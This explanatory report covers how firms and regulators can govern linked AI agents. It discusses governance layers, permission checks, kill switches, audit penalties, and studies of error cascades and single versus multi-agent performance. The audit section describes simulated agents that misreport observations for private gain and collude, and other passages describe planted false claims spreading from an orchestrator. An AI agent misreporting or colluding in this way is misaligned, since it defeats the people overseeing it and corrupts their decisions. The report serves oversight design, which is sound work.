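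Their general advice is stricter, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This arguably rules out letting the purchasing agent sign an $18,000 order by itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and keep records that link their actions to people. The centre asked for comments and proposed a project to test existing identity standards on agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, though a contract or a law can make them compulsory.

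The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work. The strictest duties apply to uses the law classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks, build in logging and design the system so people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

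Under the Act, an agent that buys desks would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would. If the screening agent relied on another company's agent to check qualifications, the Act would require the screening agent's provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule for linked agents. It assigns duties for each AI system and its supply chain, but has no separate rules for harm that arises from the interaction of two systems that each meet their own requirements. Its duty to disclose that a system is AI protects people who deal with the system directly, not other companies' agents.

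The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A firm should therefore confirm which date applies to its system.

### One authority or several?

One body with power over all the agents could fill the gaps in the desk purchase, or many bodies could fill them by each governing part of what the agents do. Political scientists call the second arrangement polycentric governance.

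A single authority could do several things that nobody can do today. It could keep one register of agents, which would make it much harder for one person to pose as 88 buyers. If a poisoned tool were spreading between companies, the authority could order every platform to stop using it at once, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Companies would also have one definition of "delivered" and one place to take a dispute.

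But a mistake by a single authority would take effect everywhere. If the authority wrongly revoked the office firm's identity, the firm's agents could not trade anywhere. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in star layouts, where an error in the orchestrator spread much further than an error in a worker. A large company that gained influence over the register could also use it to keep competitors out. It is also unclear which body could have legal power in every country where agents operate.

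Several overlapping authorities would avoid some of this. The marketplace could define delivery terms, a card network could deal with disputed payments, and a national court could enforce the contract. Each knows its own subject, and a firm that one marketplace treats badly can move to another. Ostrom found a similar approach in lasting commons, where rules fitted local conditions and the users helped to make them. Companies can also start now, without waiting for an international agreement.

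The main weakness of overlapping authorities is that each one reaches only the agents that join it. A supplier expelled from one marketplace can register with another, and the agents most likely to cause harm have the least reason to join any. Overlapping authorities may also be too slow in an emergency, because a harmful tool could spread across many platforms while their operators decide who should act. Reid and colleagues note that an operator who orders a wide halt may also have no legal protection from companies that lose money as a result.

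Aviation combines the two approaches. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but all of them follow rules set through one international organisation. Website security is similar. Many bodies, such as Let's Encrypt, issue certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to accept.

The best candidates for common rules for agents seem to be the functions that fail when they are divided, namely identity formats, notices of revoked credentials, and emergency stops. Marketplaces, payment companies and courts can handle trade terms and ordinary disputes, as they already do for people. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body could take on the identity work, but as of August 2026 none had done so.

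## When does a shared governance layer help, and what does it cost?

A firm can govern its own agents without waiting for an international standards body. Its governance layer combines the controls that earlier examples used one at a time, such as identities, permissions, structured handoffs and the power to stop agents.

### One email through the whole layer

Suppose the office firm has decided to move, and its planning agent asks a mail agent to send the landlord written notice. The firm can't take the email back, and a mistake in it could renew the lease for three years. So the mail agent doesn't have the password to the firm's email account. It can only submit a draft to the governance software, which sends the email if every check passes.

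The software first checks identity, using a digital signature that ties the request to one running copy of the planning agent and to its principal, the office manager. The permission check then confirms that the manager's approval covers ending the lease and that she hasn't withdrawn it. Permission to ask the landlord about repairs wouldn't be enough.

The handoff has required fields for the recipient, the end date and the relevant lease clause. Once they are filled in, the software compares the draft with that clause in the lease. If the draft gives 30 July and the lease gives 30 June, the software doesn't send the email. A program can't judge whether the wording counts as valid legal notice, so a person reads the text.

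Before sending the email, the software records the request, the approval, the clause and the result of every check. It then holds the email for 15 minutes so the manager can cancel it. She can also disable the mail agent.

Each part catches problems that the others miss. The permission check is meant to stop letters that nobody has approved, even accurate ones, and the comparison with the lease is meant to catch wrong dates in approved letters.

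### Maat's fixed rules

*Maat*, which raised many false alarms in fault-injection trials, does all its checking with ordinary code. Engineers list what the workflow may do in a file called the "anchor", which contains details such as price limits and approved customers. The software checks each handoff against this file before the next agent reads it. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount under a contract that allowed 10%. The software blocked the handoff because the discount broke the contract, even though the form was complete and the arithmetic was correct.

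The design has seven checks, called "gates". Four examine the plan, the handoffs, the agents' roles, and whether names and amounts stay the same throughout the job. The other three set how thorough the checks are, watch for agents that stop working, and cut off an agent that keeps failing (a "circuit breaker"). The six workflows mainly tested the handoff and consistency gates, along with the contract rules.

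The results depend heavily on how one counts the times the software stopped work without a verified fault.

| Workflow | Change in score, leaving out unverified stops | Change in score, counting them as failed work | Change in model costs, leaving out unverified stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, from enquiry to invoice | +29.1% | −15.9% | −47% |
| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% | −21% |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% | −1% |
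| Mapping business processes | +7.7% | +7.7% | About 0% |
| Online retail | +10.6% | +8.3% | −17% |
| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% | −53% |

The first column of results estimates what the rules could achieve if engineers set them up correctly, though its hospital estimate is based on only nine pairs of runs. The second column is closer to what a firm using this version would have experienced. Costs fell because stopped work needs no further calls to the model, but this is a real saving only if the work should have been stopped.

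Of the 94 stops, 45 caught a planted error and 13 caught an error that nobody had planted. All 35 false alarms came from faults in the checks. In 22 of them, the circuit breaker carried over failures from earlier trials and triggered the strictest checks, which missed source information that the agents had supplied. In eight others, the software treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing. The developer has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported new live trials.

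A firm can first run the checks in a mode that records warnings but lets work continue. This would reveal many false alarms before they interrupt anything, but it offers no protection. In the retail workflow, an agent repeatedly counted the same revenue twice, and the software only logged a warning.

Fixed rules suit work with a stable contract or policy. They can't catch a false statement that breaks no written rule.

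### Governed reasoning

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a design for decisions that need more judgement. The system, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into nine kinds of step, including retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a draft conclusion. A language model carries out each step and returns its answer in fixed fields. The model can choose the order of many steps, but the software makes some compulsory, such as a challenge after every draft decision.

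A final step assigns each case one of four levels of review. Cases marked "auto" go ahead. Cases marked "spot check" also go ahead, but people later review a 10% sample of them. Cases marked "gate" wait for a person's approval, and "hold", the strictest level, also suspends the case. The model can raise the level above the starting setting but can't lower it. Operators can halt a case at any point with a kill switch.

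The system records each step as it happens and links the entries with SHA-256 hashes, or digital fingerprints:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ∥ means the software joins the two. If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A person who controls the entire record could recalculate every later hash, so the firm should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

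Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against a health insurer's refusal to approve treatment. It decided 10 correctly (91%), compared with six (55%) and five (45%) for two standard ways of prompting a model to reason in steps. Those two methods made five and six "silent errors" respectively, which are wrong decisions that go ahead without any request for review. Cognitive Core made none, because its one wrong decision went to a person first.

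These are the paper's headline figures, but its case-by-case results show one fewer correct decision for each method (nine, five and four). In those results, Cognitive Core made two wrong decisions, but both went to a person before taking effect, so the finding of no silent errors still holds.

That finding is weaker than it looks. The two comparison methods had no way to request review, so all their mistakes were bound to be silent. Cognitive Core sent seven of the 11 cases to a person, and a system that picked seven at random would have included both errors 38% of the time. Seck also chose the cases to expose the weaknesses the design addresses. The demonstration appeals took five to eight minutes each, which would be acceptable for an insurance decision but slow for routine email.

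### The scaling study

Maat and Cognitive Core add controls to a particular workflow. Kim and colleagues asked more broadly when a group of agents beats one agent. Their study, first released in December 2025 and later revised, covers 260 configurations. Each pairs one or more of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with either a single agent or one of the four common layouts, on one of six sets of tasks.

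On financial analysis, centralised teams had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative increase of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with a team of independent agents, a relative drop of 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team divided these steps among agents that had little to do except exchange messages. Across all tasks and team layouts, the average change was close to zero.

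| Layout | Success rate | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues' figures for communication overhead compare all turns of reasoning and response, which is why independent agents have an overhead of 58% without exchanging any messages.

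Trace-level error amplification is easy to misread. It estimates, from the tokens in the agents' traces, how much extra work coordination failures create. A value of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. A simpler measure divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's:

task-level amplification = (1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

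For independent agents this is 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18, so they failed 18% more often. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average success rates. Decentralised teams had the highest success rate, even though they had more trace-level amplification than centralised teams. Trace-level amplification had no detectable effect on performance once the analysis included the other factors.

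The study's rule of thumb is that adding agents usually brings little benefit or does harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule made the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in programming and computer administration. One exception was a set of office tasks, where decentralised teams did 5.6% better even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule also became tentative after the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

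The study's full model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it predicts about 37% of the variation in results it has not seen. A much simpler version, based on the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed coordination measures add very little. The full model is better at ranking layouts than at predicting their results, and it picks the best layout for 87% of new configurations within the kinds of task it covers. A firm could use the study to decide which layouts to try first, but not to forecast how well they will work.

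### A hub that checks and a hub that relays

Orchestrators contained errors relatively well in the scaling study, but in the error-cascade experiments of Xie and colleagues, a false claim planted in the orchestrator reached every agent. The two results are compatible because an orchestrator can catch errors that start with its workers, but often nobody checks for errors that start with the orchestrator.

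*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a simple model in which a hub reduces errors only to the extent that it detects them. If workers make 100 errors and the hub catches 75, the other 25 get through. A hub that only relays messages passes on all 100, and may send them to agents that would otherwise never have seen them. On this reasoning, reducing amplification from 17.2 to 4.4 would take a detection rate of about 1 − 4.4/17.2, or 74%. This estimate is rough because the scaling study measured extra work, not surviving errors.

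A governance layer also has to act on the errors it detects. Xie and colleagues built one that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on confirmed claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender. Depending on the setting, it either labels uncertain claims or checks them against outside evidence. In its strictest setting, the layer kept a planted error out of the final product in 94% of runs.

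When the researchers removed the governance layer's power to block messages, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any governance. The checks still ran and used almost five times as many tokens as the unprotected system. In the office, this would be like software that detects the wrong date in the landlord's letter, logs the error and sends the letter anyway.

The firm can guard against the orchestrator's errors by letting workers see the original request and report any conflict between it and their instructions. A program can also compare the orchestrator's final output with the source documents, as it does with each worker's output.

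### When the hub fails

An orchestrator that crashes can stop the whole job. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents in a hierarchy usually work on different parts of a task, so adding more provides no backup. If the lease agent stops responding, the rent agent's report can't replace the missing answer.

Some designs avoid a central coordinator. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish their findings to a shared message store and build on what others have posted. Nobody assigns tasks, so no agent waits for a missing result. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step to a group of seven working agents, the group still scored 19.4%, the same as without it. But the faulty agent only returned error messages, and a plausible false finding in the store could do much more damage. The store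 itself could also fail.

The governance layer can also be a single point of failure. A fault in Maat's circuit breaker stopped healthy work 22 times, and a fault in the office firm's permission software could block every agent at once. If the software instead let everything through when it failed, an outage would remove all protection. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading and drafting during an outage while payments and outgoing letters wait. The firm should also give a second person the power to stop the agents, in case the manager is away.

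### When good rules beat a stronger model

A firm whose agents decide badly can buy a stronger model or change how the agents share and check information. Han (2026) compared these options in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*. In one task, 16 clue cards together identify the right answer out of 12. One card might rule out answers K and E. No worker sees enough cards to solve the puzzle alone.

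Under the rules, four workers running Llama 3.1 8B each copied four different cards into a fixed form. A program compared the copies with the cards and put the valid ones into a shared table, and a final call to the same model chose the answer. The comparison system ran on Llama 3.3 70B with the same cards and the same number of calls, but without these rules. The system with the smaller model did better by 58 percentage points.

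Most of the benefit came from getting the necessary clues to the final decision, as in HiddenBench. The small model was right 26% of the time with three workers who had two cards each, 96% with three workers who had four cards each, and 100% with four workers who covered all 16 cards.

The rules also helped when agents had the evidence but some of it was bad. In a task with faulty records, checking each record before it entered the shared table gave 100% accuracy, while reasoning over the unchecked records gave 0%. In another task, where several reports repeated the same wrong clue, the small model with checks beat the large model without them by 68 points.

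### Breaking the rules on purpose

A new procedure might improve results simply because it makes agents think longer. To rule this out, Han kept each procedure in place but broke the information it relied on. For example, one rule sends questions to agents according to their published expertise. In the broken version, the expertise labels no longer show who knows what. Han calculates

Γ = (gain with the valid rule) − (gain with the broken rule)

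If valid labels raise accuracy by 30 points and useless labels raise it by 5, then Γ is 25 points. If both raise it by 30, Γ is zero and the labels don't explain the improvement.

A related test varied only whether one false record entered the shared evidence. The record was correctly formatted, so it passed a format check. Comparing it with the original card kept it out and raised accuracy by 50 points.

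The value of rules also depends on the model. Han tested three stronger models on tasks where they could work out the answer from the raw records. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from valid rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with valid rules than with broken ones. There were only ten pairs of runs per task, but the pattern makes sense. A strong model can sort through the records by itself if it has them all, but it still can't use information it never receives, and being able to reason well doesn't authorize it to spend the firm's money.

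### Audits, penalties and checkability

Rules against false reports work only if somebody can tell when an agent breaks them. Checkability is how well an inspection can distinguish a true report from a false one. The office firm can check a rent figure against a landlord's offer, but it can't easily check a claim that staff will "love the area".

Han simulated agents that could profit from misreporting what they had observed. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5% and cut the share of decisions captured by private interests from 67.6% to 39.8%. Audited agents also did 13.5 points better than unaudited agents that had more reliable private information. When audits could not recognise false reports, none of the four penalty levels brought any improvement.

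The reason follows from the condition for deterring collusion, in which the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. If a is the chance of an audit, c is the chance that an audit recognises a false report, and S is the penalty, then

expected penalty = a × c × S

If 10% of reports are audited and audits recognise half of the false reports they check, a $400 penalty deters a false report only when the agent would gain less than 0.1 × 0.5 × $400 = $20 from it. If audits never recognise false reports, even a million-dollar penalty has no effect. This part of the result was more or less inevitable, because the simulated agents responded only to penalties they could receive.

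It is less clear whether language-model agents would respond the same way. In a trial with Llama and Mistral models, all 2,400 reports were honest under every condition, so audits had no cheating to deter. Audits can still help by removing bad evidence. In another experiment, a language model made the final decision from reports by simulated agents, and checkable audits of 25% of the reports raised its accuracy from 46.7% to 80.0%. Reorganising the accepted reports into a neater shared table did not detectably improve the results.

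Han's tasks are mostly artificial, and using the same number of model calls does not make the total cost equal. So the results are better evidence of which kinds of rule can work than of how much a firm would gain.

### What the checks cost

Xie and colleagues measured how the cost of their governance layer rises with its strictness. The table shows averages across their attack tests and compares the layer with agents that review their own messages.

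| Method | Usable results without the planted error | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, fast mode | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strict mode | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fast mode provides most of the protection. The strict mode adds five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. The balanced mode concentrates its outside checks on the most influential agents, such as the orchestrator. These figures come from deliberate attacks, and the researchers built the knowledge base that the layer used to verify claims. A firm with less complete reference material is likely to get weaker protection.

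Token counts also don't measure waiting time, so a firm should measure it separately. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that multi-agent tasks used about half as many tokens as single-agent ones but took longer than any other type. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that groups use fewer tokens for the same work.

False alarms can cost more than the checks themselves. A check is worthwhile if

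q × d × L > k + (1 − q) × f × F

where q is the chance that an action is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss from an error, k is the cost of running the check, f is the false-alarm rate and F is the cost of each false alarm.

Suppose 1% of the firm's routine emails contain an error that costs $50. A check costs 5 cents, catches 80% of the errors, and wrongly stops 5% of good emails, each of which takes $10 of the manager's time to release. The check prevents 40 cents of losses per email and costs about 55 cents, so the firm is better off without it. For the notice to the landlord, where an error might cost $300,000, the check prevents $2,400 of expected losses for the same 55 cents.

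### Would one capable agent do better?

The cheapest way to avoid coordination failures is to have nothing to coordinate. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a group derives from C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than their source does:

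I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much information one thing contains about another. A summary of a lease, for example, can't contain more information about the notice deadline than the lease itself. The argument assumes that one agent is allowed to read everything and can make full use of it.

Many experiments that seem to favour groups also give them more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single quick answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results, usually by a vote. Groups scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that combined several answers in this way or had a matched budget.

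Long tasks are the main exception, because agents make more mistakes as their history grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh these mistakes against the information lost in handoffs between agents. In their illustrative example, an agent checking a ledger fails on about 1% of entries at first and 5% by the 22nd, and each handoff reduces the chance of success by about 2%. One agent would then complete a 20-entry ledger without error 57% of the time, while four agents handling five entries each would succeed 71% of the time. With only six entries, one agent would do slightly better than two, at 92% against 91%.

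Anchan and Sen then measured both losses for a real model, gpt-oss-20b, on a similar task. They predicted that splitting the work would start to help at ten steps. Splitting did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within nine points of their prediction each time. A single agent can get some of the same benefit by summarising its finished work and clearing its history, although the summary may lose information too.

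For the office firm, this supports starting with one agent. Good reasons to add a second include long tasks, confidential documents, and the need to keep the agent that proposes a payment from also making it. A single agent needs no rules for handoffs or votes, but it still needs limited permissions, a record of its actions, and someone who can stop it before it sends the wrong letter to the landlord.
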